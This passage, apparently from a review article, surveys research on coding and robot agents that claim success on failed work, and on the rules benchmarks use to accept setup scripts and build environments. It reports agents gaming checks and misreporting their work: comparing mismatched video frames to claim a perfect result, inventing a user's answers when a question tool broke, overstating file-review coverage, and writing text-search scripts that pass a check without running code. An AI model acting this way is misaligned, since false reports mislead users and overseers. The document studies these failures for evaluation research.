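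Li and colleagues list projects without a complete test suite among the failures, because the agent cannot confirm that such a build works. Time and memory limits also prevent the agent from confirming builds. These limits account for 61% of build failures in C and C++ projects, and Li and colleagues expect more time and resources to resolve most of these failures.

Li and colleagues also tested the framework on 152 tasks from established bug-fixing benchmarks. They report a build success rate of 79.6% with GPT-5 in their text, but their tables show 120 of 152, or 78.9%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 90.8%. These rates are much higher than RepoLaunch's scores on Multi-Docker-Eval, but they measure something different and come from a newer framework, newer models and mostly much better-known projects, such as Django and Redis.

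### A working build and a test that exposes the bug

Suppose RepoLaunch prepares the website project that contains the faulty `page_count` function. It installs everything correctly, and all the project's existing tests pass. The Verify Agent accepts the build, and a person who inspects it agrees that it is complete. But none of the existing tests covers ten items at four per page. If the framework submits a script that runs only those tests, the script passes both before and after the fix, and Multi-Docker-Eval counts the task as failed.

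The same container then counts as a success in Li and colleagues' audit and a failure in the benchmark. A framework could have 98% precision by the first standard and 40% by the second, and both measurements would be correct. Which standard matters depends on the user. A developer who wants to start work on the website needs a complete build, while someone testing whether an agent can fix the page-count bug also needs a test that exposes it.

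Li and colleagues report both build success and correct test results for the same 152 tasks. With GPT-5, RepoLaunch built 120 projects (79%), and the Organize Agent finished its work on 107 of them. The fail-to-pass tests that people had already confirmed gave the right results in 98, or 64% of all 152 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5, that last share was 84%.

The difference was much larger for SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent that Li and colleagues gave the same job. It built 18 of 27 Go projects, but its output correctly identified the fail-to-pass tests in only four. It had to write a script that could rebuild each project and report the status of its tests, and a successful build didn't guarantee that the script would work.

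If the 107 finished tasks count as RepoLaunch's submissions, its precision was 92%. Yet it submitted 9 of the 54 tasks that didn't end in verified success (17%), close to the 15% from Multi-Docker-Eval. The two experiments differ too much for the similar rates to show that the judge stayed the same, but RepoLaunch's results do show that a framework can have very high precision without being especially good at withholding its failures.

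Sometimes no existing test exposes the change. When Li and colleagues collected new tasks from GitHub, RepoLaunch finished its work on 710 C and C++ tasks, but only 253 of them had a fail-to-pass test. They think this is mostly because many code changes come without one. Their evidence is that the framework recovered such tests from 92% of the finished tasks known to have them. When a change has no such test, even a perfect build can't pass a fail-to-pass check unless somebody writes a new one.

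### The same tasks with newer models

*Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reran both frameworks on all 334 tasks with three newer models. The last column in each half of the table again shows what the figures would be if the frameworks had submitted all their correct results.

| Model | RepoLaunch: committed / verified | Wrong results accepted | SWE-Builder: committed / verified | Wrong results accepted |
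|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.81% / 11.08% | 36% | 34.13% / 17.96% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 63.77% / 14.67% | 58% | 51.20% / 21.56% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.27% / 23.35% | 51% | 60.77% / 32.33% | 42% |

These results support the original explanation better than the original data did. With every model, RepoLaunch accepted a larger share of its wrong results than SWE-Builder did, so its lower success rate can't explain all of the difference in precision. With GPT-5.5, the two frameworks submitted almost the same number of results, but 38% of RepoLaunch's submissions worked, compared with 53% of SWE-Builder's.

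Shi and colleagues describe a version of RepoLaunch that extracts test results across languages and platforms, which fits the 2026 framework. If that is the version they ran, its judge may still be good at recognising complete builds, but that isn't what the benchmark measures. They report that RepoLaunch tends to produce a container that runs and to treat it as ready when the tests still can't run.

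The rerun isn't directly comparable with the first experiment. SWE-Builder did worse with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek-v3.1 a year earlier, when it verified 37.72%, and the model is unlikely to be the reason. Shi and colleagues allowed each task 90 minutes, and differences in the time limit or other settings may have reduced the number of results SWE-Builder got right. They were also testing both frameworks as competitors to their own system, SpecBuild.

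SpecBuild tries several ways of setting up a project in parallel and submits the first one that its own agent judges complete. This is a form of retrying, and the results mostly match the earlier calculation that more tries leave precision unchanged. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single agent submitted 31.4% of projects as complete, and 22.2% of projects were verified, for a precision of 71%. Running five independent copies raised both rates slightly, with a precision of 70%. Planning different routes in advance raised the rates to 42.2% and 29.9%, again with a precision of 71%. Precision fell to 66% only in the full system, which also prepares repairs for commands it predicts will fail.

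With GPT-5.5, the full system committed 74.85% and verified 58.38%. It accepted 40% of its wrong results, almost the same share as SWE-Builder with that model, but 78% of its submissions worked.

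## What an agent's claim to be done is worth as evidence

When an agent judges its own work, the value of its completion claim as evidence depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, where *t* is how often it claims success when the work is right and *f* is how often it claims success when the work is wrong. If the ratio is near 1, the user learns almost nothing from the claim.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives enough data to calculate this ratio for agents that control robot arms. The benchmark has 30 tabletop tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or finding a fake coin with a balance. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task in simulation through 13 control interfaces. An episode ended only when the agent declared completion, gave up or ran out of time, even if it had already reached the goal. A hidden scorer then checked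 whether the agent had succeeded.

Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. With 390 episodes per agent, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, claimed completion | 273 | 280 |
| Succeeded, made no claim | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, claimed completion | 96 | 78 |
| Failed, made no claim | 21 | 32 |

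Both agents claimed all their successes, so *t* is 1 and the ratio is about 1.2 for Claude Code and 1.4 for Codex. A completion claim raises the chance that Claude Code succeeded from 70% to 74%, and the chance that Codex succeeded from 72% to 78%. The absence of a claim is much better evidence, since all 53 episodes without one were failures.

Agents aren't always this quick to claim success. In the customer-service runs that Advani analysed, they did so in 36% of failures.

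### Four routes to a false claim

An agent may declare a task complete without checking its work at all. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code had to use a real robot arm to stand dominoes in a row that would topple onto a toy. It wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then declared the task complete. In two attempts at the same layout, Claude Code took 27 replies when it moved the arm one action at a time, and the whole chain fell. It stopped after five replies when it used programs instead, and the chain broke at the first domino.

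An agent may instead run a check that tests the wrong thing, as the agent that ran `infer --help` and saw no error did. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler example from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. The agent had to design the circuitry of an 8-bit game console so that its simulated video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. It didn't have the reference image, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the circuit's output with that.

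The agent first cut the mismatch by more than 99% with real fixes. It then eliminated the remaining mismatch by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the circuit. Those two frames matched, and it reported pixel-perfect output. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

Sometimes the check shows a failure and the agent explains it away. Li and colleagues found three runs in which the agent noticed a discrepancy while testing its work and dismissed it, attributing it to a defect in its own test code, a fix already made during the run, or behaviour that existed before it started. In all three runs, the grader's tests failed on the item the agent had dismissed.

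Finally, a report can describe work that never happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that had to interview a user about a software plan and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen questions. The agent invented a choice for each one, saved them in a file as the user's decisions, and presented a summary. The confused user asked where the answers had come from.

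An agent that skips a check, checks the wrong thing or dismisses the result ends up wrong about the state of its work. It can also misreport its own actions, for example by inventing an interview, even if the resulting plan happens to suit the user.

### How good are agents' own checks?

Agents working in a terminal almost never skip checking their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark. Three language models read the recording of each run and marked the first point where the agent had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was correct at that point.

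The agents checked 99.53% of these first solutions, although the framework's basic instructions didn't tell them to. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no problem, the solution was right just 51.52% of the time.

That last figure sounds like a coin toss, but only 32% of the first solutions were right to begin with. A clean check raised the chance from 32% to 52%, which is useful but not enough to justify submitting the work. The averages also hide large differences between models:

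| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Clean checks that were right | Caught errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of these models, caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did. A check that found no errors multiplied the odds that the solution was correct by about three for Qwen3.5-9B and by less than two for GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5's clean checks were right more than twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B's, because far more of its solutions were correct to begin with. GPT-5.5 may catch a smaller share of its errors because they are harder to spot, but the data don't show whether this is the reason.

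These figures describe the first round of checks, not the agents' final claims. Agents repaired about half of the errors they caught, and average accuracy rose from 32% for the first solution to 57% at the end of the run. So checking helps, even if a clean result is weak evidence. The labels also contain some noise. On 20 recordings with human-reviewed labels, the three judging models were right 77% to 87% of the time.

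### What the final reports contain

Li and colleagues read all 45 failed runs of the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen framework on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Ten of those runs ended without a final report. In each of the other 35, the agent stated in its final report that it had verified every requirement.

The 35 reports account for 78% of the failures, close to the rates in RUIBench. The review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often such reports are correct, and another model might write them differently. But a user of this pairing could not have identified any of the 35 bad results by looking for an admission that something was unverified.

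Asking the agent to check again didn't help much either. Before letting an agent finish, openJiuwen can send a message asking it to recheck every stated requirement, and it did so in 54 of the 63 tasks. In the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, the message led to extra testing but never decided the outcome. On the game-console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating its faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match.

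### Missing evidence and misread evidence

An agent may falsely claim completion because it never obtained evidence of the failure or because it misjudged the evidence it had. RUIBench helps separate these causes. Its framework sends the agent new camera images after every reply that moves an arm. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the task instruction, the hint and the last images each agent had received before claiming completion. The model recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also accepted 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, so it wasn't simply rejecting most claims.

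Codex and the fresh judge both run on GPT-6 Astra, so the model could recognise most of the failures that Codex had claimed as successes. In one simulated episode, Codex mentioned in its closing message that a blue domino had fallen over, but still declared the task done. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain.

So the agent already had the relevant evidence when it made most of these false claims. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without requesting another look at the scene, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way, but another look would often have given them only information they already had.

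The judge's results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune correctly, and a T-shirt-folding task that neither agent completed. Missing evidence probably accounts for a larger share of the false claims on these seven tasks than on the other 23. On the T-shirt task, a misalignment of two centimetres spans only about eight pixels in the main camera's image.

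Terminal tasks seem to show the opposite pattern. In the Terminal-Bench 4 review, the agent had noticed a sign of failure in only 3 of the 35 runs with a final report. That count isn't directly comparable with the robot results, because a fresh reader might find overlooked warnings in some of the other 32. There is still good reason to expect a real difference, because a camera shows a fallen domino even if the agent isn't looking for one, while a terminal mostly shows the output of commands the agent chose to run. If the agent never compares the right frames, it never sees the 123 wrong pixels.

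An agent that lacks evidence needs a better check, but one that misreads evidence may keep misreading it however much it gets. Bai and colleagues tested software that checked each grasp and placement and reported failures to Claude Code. The share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% without these checks to 81.2% with them, and to 75.0% when the software also tried to correct the failed action.

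The falling percentages are weak evidence of progress because each condition had only 60 episodes. They correspond to 14 false claims in 16 failures, 13 in 16, and 15 in 20. The number of false claims hardly changed, and the last condition had the lowest success rate. Checking single actions also can't catch every failure, since a robot can grasp and place every block correctly and still build the wrong house.

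### Misreporting doesn't require failed work

So far, a claim has counted as false when the work behind it failed. A claim can also be false because the agent didn't do what it reported doing. If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, it has misreported its work even if the file was irrelevant. But an agent that runs a poor test and describes it accurately hasn't misreported anything, even if its code is broken.

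*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark built around this second question. In each of five scenarios, including a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments service, the agent is asked to review a collection of files and explain how it scoped its review. A program then checks the record of the agent's tool use to see which files it opened, so nobody needs to guess the agent's intent or judge the quality of its review.

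The test for opening a file is lenient, because a file counts as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, which covered twelve models. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

A model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the report misled the user. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The mix varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 made an explicit false claim in 64% of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in 19%. For Grok 4.6, those shares were 10% and 66%. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

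Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody still had to read the remaining files.

Misreporting is also common outside benchmarks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. It compared each report with the record of what the agent had done beforehand. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

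They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done", but the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check had run on the previous version.

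Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Agents therefore seem to invent work much less often than they draw too much from work they really did. But the sample contains only problems that users noticed, and a broken feature is easier to notice than a file the agent never opened.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the error typically took three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. A few cases took much longer, which raised the average to nearly 13 minutes.

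### Why the rates differ so much

Zhang's study gives a far lower figure. It found severe overselling, meaning a seriously misleading account of success, in about 2% of real coding sessions. The rates from the three studies are easier to compare with their denominators beside them:

| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report, among incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
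| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report, among all runs | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim, among sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling, among SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling, among Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% |

Zhang's study covers 8,600 sessions, but the 2% figure applies only to those from SWE-chat. The rate across both collections is about 1%.

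Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tedious reviews with evidence scattered across many files, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates measure how often agents mislead users under those conditions, so they can't be applied to a typical bug fix.

Yang and colleagues and Zhang both used SWE-chat, so the difference between 37% and 1.8% needs another explanation. One reason is that Yang and colleagues count a report if even one of its claims is bad. The reports they used to test an automatic detector averaged nearly six checkable claims, so even fairly accurate agents will often get one wrong.

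A bigger reason is probably Zhang's threshold for severity. To count as severe, a misleading claim must either have serious consequences, such as hiding an untested change that is already live, or involve flagrant conduct, such as inventing test results. The rubric excludes honest mistakes and counts doubtful cases as not severe. Zhang's team also used a second model to challenge every severe verdict while refining the rubric.

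In one of the rubric's examples, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Under the rubric, this is overselling but not severe, because the agent had a real basis for its belief and the user could check the link at a glance. The "Done" report about the wrong repository would probably not be severe either, yet Yang and colleagues count it in full.

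The 37% is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to check a report before relying on it, while the 1.8% is closer to the chance that a session contains something a company would treat as an incident. Transluce's own sessions had a much lower rate than SWE-chat, but they involved different people, tasks and models, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

### Why agents claim success on failed work

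Li and colleagues attribute the problem to a missing acceptance criterion. None of the frameworks they studied shows the agent the grader's tests, so the agent has to write its own, and tests that an agent writes for its own code can repeat the code's misunderstanding. The agent may do much better when the task supplies a decisive check. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof and compile it. The compiler rejected the first attempt and identified the faulty line, and the agent fixed it.

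This explains checks that test the wrong thing better than it explains other causes of false claims. Codex had both the evidence that a domino had fallen and the requirement that the chain reach the bell. In OverclaimBench, it was clear which files the agent had to review. The missing criterion wasn't decisive even on the game-console task. In another framework, DeepSeek Harness, the same model also had to build its own comparison, but it repaired the remaining defect and passed every test.

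Lost context is a plausible explanation for premature completion claims in long runs, but deleted text was not the main cause in Kimi K3's openJiuwen runs or in OverclaimBench. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so frameworks often replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. An agent might then forget that a test had failed or that some files were still unread. openJiuwen summarised the conversation in only one of Kimi K3's 63 runs, and that summary kept the important results and a note of where to resume. In OverclaimBench, all the input files fitted within every model's limit. Poor recall could still have contributed, because a model can overlook something in a long conversation even when no text has been deleted.

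Delegation may be an exception. When an agent hands part of a review to other agents, it may see only those agents' summaries of what they read. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 additional reviews, either requiring or prohibiting delegation. Agents required to delegate covered more files, but when a Claude model still left a review incomplete, its report was more likely to mislead the user. The GPT models misled users in nearly all their incomplete reviews under both conditions.

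Smyth and colleagues lean towards training as the explanation. Developers train agents by rewarding runs that a grader judges successful. If the grader mostly sees the final report, a confident account of unfinished work can be rewarded as much as finished work, and an honest admission may be rewarded less. On easy tasks, agents that claim to have done the work have generally done it. As the work gets longer and duller, doing it takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little.

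Some of their data fit this account well. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the claim reflected the agent's estimate of its progress, it should become more common as the agent read more. The robot results also fit, since GPT-6 Astra could recognise a failure when that was its only job but often didn't report the same failure when acting as Codex. Distraction could equally explain the robot results, because the model had no long conversation or plan of its own to attend to when it was only judging.

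More direct evidence comes from an older model, OpenAI's o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. That training may not have carried over because the reviews were possible to complete and the agents had stopped early. Smyth and colleagues didn't run a training experiment, so they can't say how much of the behaviour comes from the reward.

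Even with the right incentives, an agent needs to know how to find its mistakes. Luo and colleagues tested whether training could teach this. They let a small model produce a complete solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and then trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the run. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on TerminalBench 2.1 rose from 46.4% to 63.3%. Training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it only to 55.1%, perhaps because those runs showed it how to repair the stronger model's mistakes rather than its own. The gain suggests that poor checking is partly a lack of skill. But Luo and colleagues kept only runs that ended in success, so the training contained no examples of an agent reporting that it had failed.

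## What counts as a working setup script

Agents' own checks miss too many faults to establish whether a setup script works, so a framework or benchmark needs a rule for accepting one. Some rules require only that the script end without an error, while the strictest require that an experiment from the project's research paper run again and write new results. A stricter rule usually accepts fewer faulty scripts but takes more work to write and run, and every rule rejects some correct scripts.

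### The script exits with code zero

A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command. If it fails to install a library and then prints "done", it returns zero, because the printing succeeded. A correct script can also return a nonzero code, for example if its last line tries to create a folder that already exists.

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) asked language models for scripts to set up 329 Python projects and 665 Java and Kotlin projects, after excluding every project that a simple standard script could handle. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4o, wrote scripts that exited with zero for 310 of the Python projects, but only 22 of those scripts installed everything the code imports. For Java and Kotlin, 547 scripts exited with zero, and 196 of the projects then compiled.

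The high number of zeros has a lot to do with how the researchers assembled the agent's scripts. They kept only the commands that had returned zero during the agent's session, so a script will probably end without an error whether or not the agent finished the job.

Some omissions never produce an error. In one case, a model wrote a script for tablib, a Python library for tables of data. The script ran cleanly but left out the optional packages that tablib needs for some file formats.

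### The build leaves a binary

A compiler turns C or C++ source code into binaries, which are files of machine code. Tools that compile such projects in bulk have often counted a build as complete if it leaves at least one binary. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this rule accepts failed builds.

The compiler turns each source file into an intermediate binary, and a later step links these into the finished program. If linking fails, the intermediate files stay on the disk. Many projects also contain vendored packages, which are copies of other people's code kept inside the repository. A vendored compression library may build even if the program that needs it doesn't.

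To measure the effect, the researchers drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub, after removing copies, coursework and projects with fewer than 50 stars. Twelve graduate students spent about 150 hours building and labelling them. The 148 projects they could build form the benchmark, each with a list of the binaries that a correct build produces. "Completion" means that at least one binary of any kind exists, while "strict success" means that every file named on the list exists. The last two columns of the table are based on these two measures.

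| Method | Completion | Strict success | Completions that were strict successes | Other builds that left a binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHCC, a program with fixed rules | 30.2% | 10.1% | 33% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt without feedback | 64.9% | 37.2% | 57% | 44% |
| Best agent, also on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.2% | 67.6% | 79% | 54% |

A completed build from the best agent is much more likely to be right than one from GHCC, but the agent's failures also leave a binary more than twice as often as GHCC's. This is probably because a better agent gets further before it fails, and so compiles more files. The completion rule's error rate therefore isn't fixed, and a rate measured on GHCC can't be used to correct the agent's score.

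The rule also rejects some correct installations. Some C++ libraries consist entirely of header files, which other programs include in their own source, so installing them correctly produces no binary.

Matching file names is better but can still misjudge a build. A program with the right name may crash as soon as it starts, and a build that leaves out one optional tool fails the strict measure even if the main program works. Build-Bench also reports a flexible measure that requires only one file from the list, where the best agent scores 73.0%.

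An agent's success rate depends on the choice of projects as well as the rule for counting success. CompileAgent, an earlier agent, succeeded on 89% of a benchmark of well-known projects averaging over 8,000 stars, but its strict success rate on Build-Bench was about 50%.

*EnvAgent* (2026) introduces a different benchmark, also called EnvBench, with checks tailored to each of its 54 repositories. These test for particular files, folders and environment variables (named settings that programs read), then run a few commands. Most of these commands don't start the full application, so an environment could pass every check and still fail in use.

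### Every import resolves

Many Python projects have nothing to compile, so Eliseeva and colleagues check imports, the lines where a file names the packages it uses. After the setup script finishes, they run pyright, a program that reads code without executing it. Pyright counts the imports it can't match to an installed package, and the setup script passes if the count is zero.

This check can accept an environment that fails as soon as the code runs. Suppose the website from the earlier examples connects to its database through a Python package that relies on a system library the script never installed. Pyright finds the package's files and reports no errors, but the import crashes when Python executes it.

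To see how often the check rejects good work, two of the researchers with professional Python experience wrote scripts by hand for 30 of the projects. All 30 scripts exited with code zero, but only 20 passed the check. Some projects determine a package's name at runtime, which pyright can't resolve. Others still import Python 2 modules that Python 3 doesn't include. In six of the ten that failed, pyright reported only one or two missing imports.

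Even a perfect agent might therefore score well below 100% on this benchmark. The low scores of real agents are still informative, though, because the best automatic method passed on only three of the same 30 projects.

For Java and Kotlin, the benchmark compiles the project instead. This check covers more of the environment, but a project that compiles can still fail when it runs.

### The tests load, run or pass

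*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes Dockerfiles for Python projects and reports its results on 420 repositories. All 420 Dockerfiles built, but the paper counts a setup as successful only if the project's tests can run in the resulting container, which was true for 361 of them (86.0%). The tests didn't have to pass, since they may fail for reasons unrelated to the setup.

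"Could run" here means that the command `pytest --collect-only` gives no error, according to a copy of the developers' README on the code-hosting site GitLink. This command loads the test files and lists their tests without running them. The website would therefore pass even if the container had no database and every test failed on its first query. A correct environment would fail if the project had one abandoned test file that imports a deleted module. The developers write that tests that can't run are common, and they suggest alternatives such as requiring only 80% of the tests to run.

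*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accepts an environment only if the test program started, finished and printed a summary such as "5 passed, 2 failed". A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges this by reading the record of the agent's session, focusing on the output of the last command. A missing package or a crash counts against the environment, but a failed assertion, where the code ran but gave an unexpected value, does not, because the test was at least able to run.

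The rule treats every failed assertion as a fault in the project's code, which is sometimes wrong. If the script installs a newer date library that formats dates differently, the website's tests will fail on assertions even though the environment is at fault. The rule also rejects a correct environment if a bug in the project crashes the test program.

The judge agreed with human experts on 98.04% of 460 runs. It accepted two runs that the experts rejected and rejected seven that they accepted. But the experts applied the same criteria, so the figure measures how reliably the judge applies the criteria, not how often the criteria correctly identify a working environment.

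Requiring tests to pass would catch the date library if it broke enough tests. But a threshold like RepoLaunch's, which requires most tests to pass, would accept the website if 95 of its 100 tests passed, even if the other five were the only ones that used the database. It would also reject a faithful copy of an old release if most of its tests had failed for its developers too.

The developers' own results are a better standard for such a project. Eliseeva and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, made for an agent called ExecutionAgent, that compares the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests with those in logs from the project's own automated test runs. This works only for projects that make these logs available, and people still had to inspect each result to decide whether the build and the tests had succeeded.

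### A test changes its result

An environment for testing bug fixes also needs a fail-to-pass test, and the SWE-Factory pipeline checks for one with the exit-code rule described earlier.

A script returns the exit code of its last command, which may not be the test command. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the script restores some of the project's files after the tests, so its exit code would show whether the restore succeeded. They therefore save the test command's exit code as soon as the tests finish and print it with a fixed label. When people read 2,085 test logs, their judgments matched the printed code every time.

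The rule accepts tests that couldn't start before the fix and rejects complete environments whose tests don't expose the bug.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, used a stronger version of this rule to build 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 repositories. In their pipeline, the agent writes the verifier as well as the environment:

1. A language model splits a developer's change into the fix and the tests that came with it. The pipeline discards changes without tests.
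2. The agent starts with the new tests already in place. It installs what the project needs, and two special commands let it switch between the faulty and the fixed code.
3. The agent writes a script, `evaluation.sh`, that must report its result through the exit code alone. The script can run the developers' tests or new ones that the agent writes.
4. A detector reads the script and rejects it if it only matches text in the source files.
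5. The framework runs the script on both versions of the code. It accepts the script if the exit code is nonzero on the faulty version and zero on the fixed one. Otherwise the agent learns what went wrong and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns.

On changes set aside for testing, this loop of checking and revising raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. Retrying is less risky here than with a lenient judge, because a script that can't run the project will usually fail on both versions. Retrying still gives the agent more chances to find a script that passes for the wrong reason, so the detector runs inside the loop.

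### Telling two versions apart without running them

The faulty and fixed versions of a program differ in their text, so a script can distinguish them without executing either. For the page-count bug, one line is enough:

```bash
grep -q "math.ceil" pages.py
```

The `grep` command searches a file for a piece of text and returns zero if it finds a match. This line fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as the rule requires, even in a container without Python. But it is useless for testing anyone else's fix, because it would accept the old function with an added comment that mentions `math.ceil` and reject `-(-items // per_page)`, which also rounds up correctly.

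Agents do write scripts like this. Chen and colleagues show a script, written for a bug in a Scala project, that searched the source for particular code structures. They also tested nine models on 320 code changes across eight groups of languages, and reported success rates with the superficial scripts included and excluded. The last column below is calculated from those two rates.

| Model | Script told the versions apart | Script also passed the detector | Superficial share |
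|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 8% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.5% | 78.4% | 5% |

Removing the superficial scripts reverses the order of these three models. The researchers trained Qwen-Next-80A3 themselves, using successful runs that contained no superficial scripts.

The detector is a language model, so it can be wrong. In full-scale production, the Qwen model both writes the scripts and checks them for tricks, so a trick it doesn't recognise could get through. This also makes the model's low share of superficial scripts harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that training discouraged them, but training that filters out detected tricks could also leave a model with the tricks a detector misses.

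Some scripts are hard to classify by reading them. A script that starts Python, loads the website and then searches the source for `math.ceil` does execute code, but its result still depends on the text. A mechanical test that could help is to make the corrected `page_count` raise an error on its first line and leave the rest of the function unchanged. A script that relies on calling the function will then fail, while a text search will still pass.

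A detector can also be too strict. If a developer's fix only corrects a setting in a configuration file, searching that file for the new setting may be a reasonable test.

Even after these checks, Chen and colleagues found tasks with vague descriptions, containers that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that didn't match the description. They built another agent to judge each task's quality, and it was right on 78.72% of human-labelled examples.

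### A real experiment runs again

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests an environment by using it for its intended purpose. Its 51 tasks come from published research in machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing. In each task, an agent receives a paper, its code and a new virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and must set up the machine so that a particular experiment from the paper runs.

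After the agent stops, a hidden verifier runs a small version of that experiment. It scans the log for common faults such as missing packages and crashes. If it finds none, it checks for the outputs or other evidence that this experiment should produce.

One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning a language model with little compute. The verifier trains a model for three steps on 64 examples and requires new, non-empty output files, including one produced by a central part of the method. The files must be new because files left over from an earlier run would otherwise pass.

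GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's library, built a toy model with it, and reported success when the toy model ran. The verifier's run stopped with an error because the real experiment needed the `huggingface_hub` package, which the toy model didn't use.

Across five models, agents succeeded in 74 of 255 runs. Another 99 runs passed the scan for common faults but didn't produce the required evidence. A verifier that stopped after the scan would have accepted all 173 of these runs, though only 43% of them had succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 12 of its failed runs itself, each time after running a meaningful check on the project. These checks were aimed at the wrong target, were weaker than the verifier's, or missed a requirement of the task.

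The experiment rule can also give the wrong result. Three training steps may work on a machine that would run out of memory during the full experiment, and they don't show whether the paper's results hold. A correct environment could fail if it writes its output somewhere the verifier doesn't check. The researchers reduced this risk by accepting several locations and by confirming that a reference setup passed each of the 51 verifiers.

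The main drawback is that people had to write every verifier and reference setup by hand, which limits DeployBench to 51 tasks, while SWE-Universe has more than 800,000.

DeployBench also runs the experiment on the machine the agent leaves behind, rather than one rebuilt from a script, so an environment can pass even if nobody could recreate it. Repo2Run is much less strict about the project's tests but stricter about the setup, because its Dockerfile has to build the environment from scratch.

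### Why a correct script stops working

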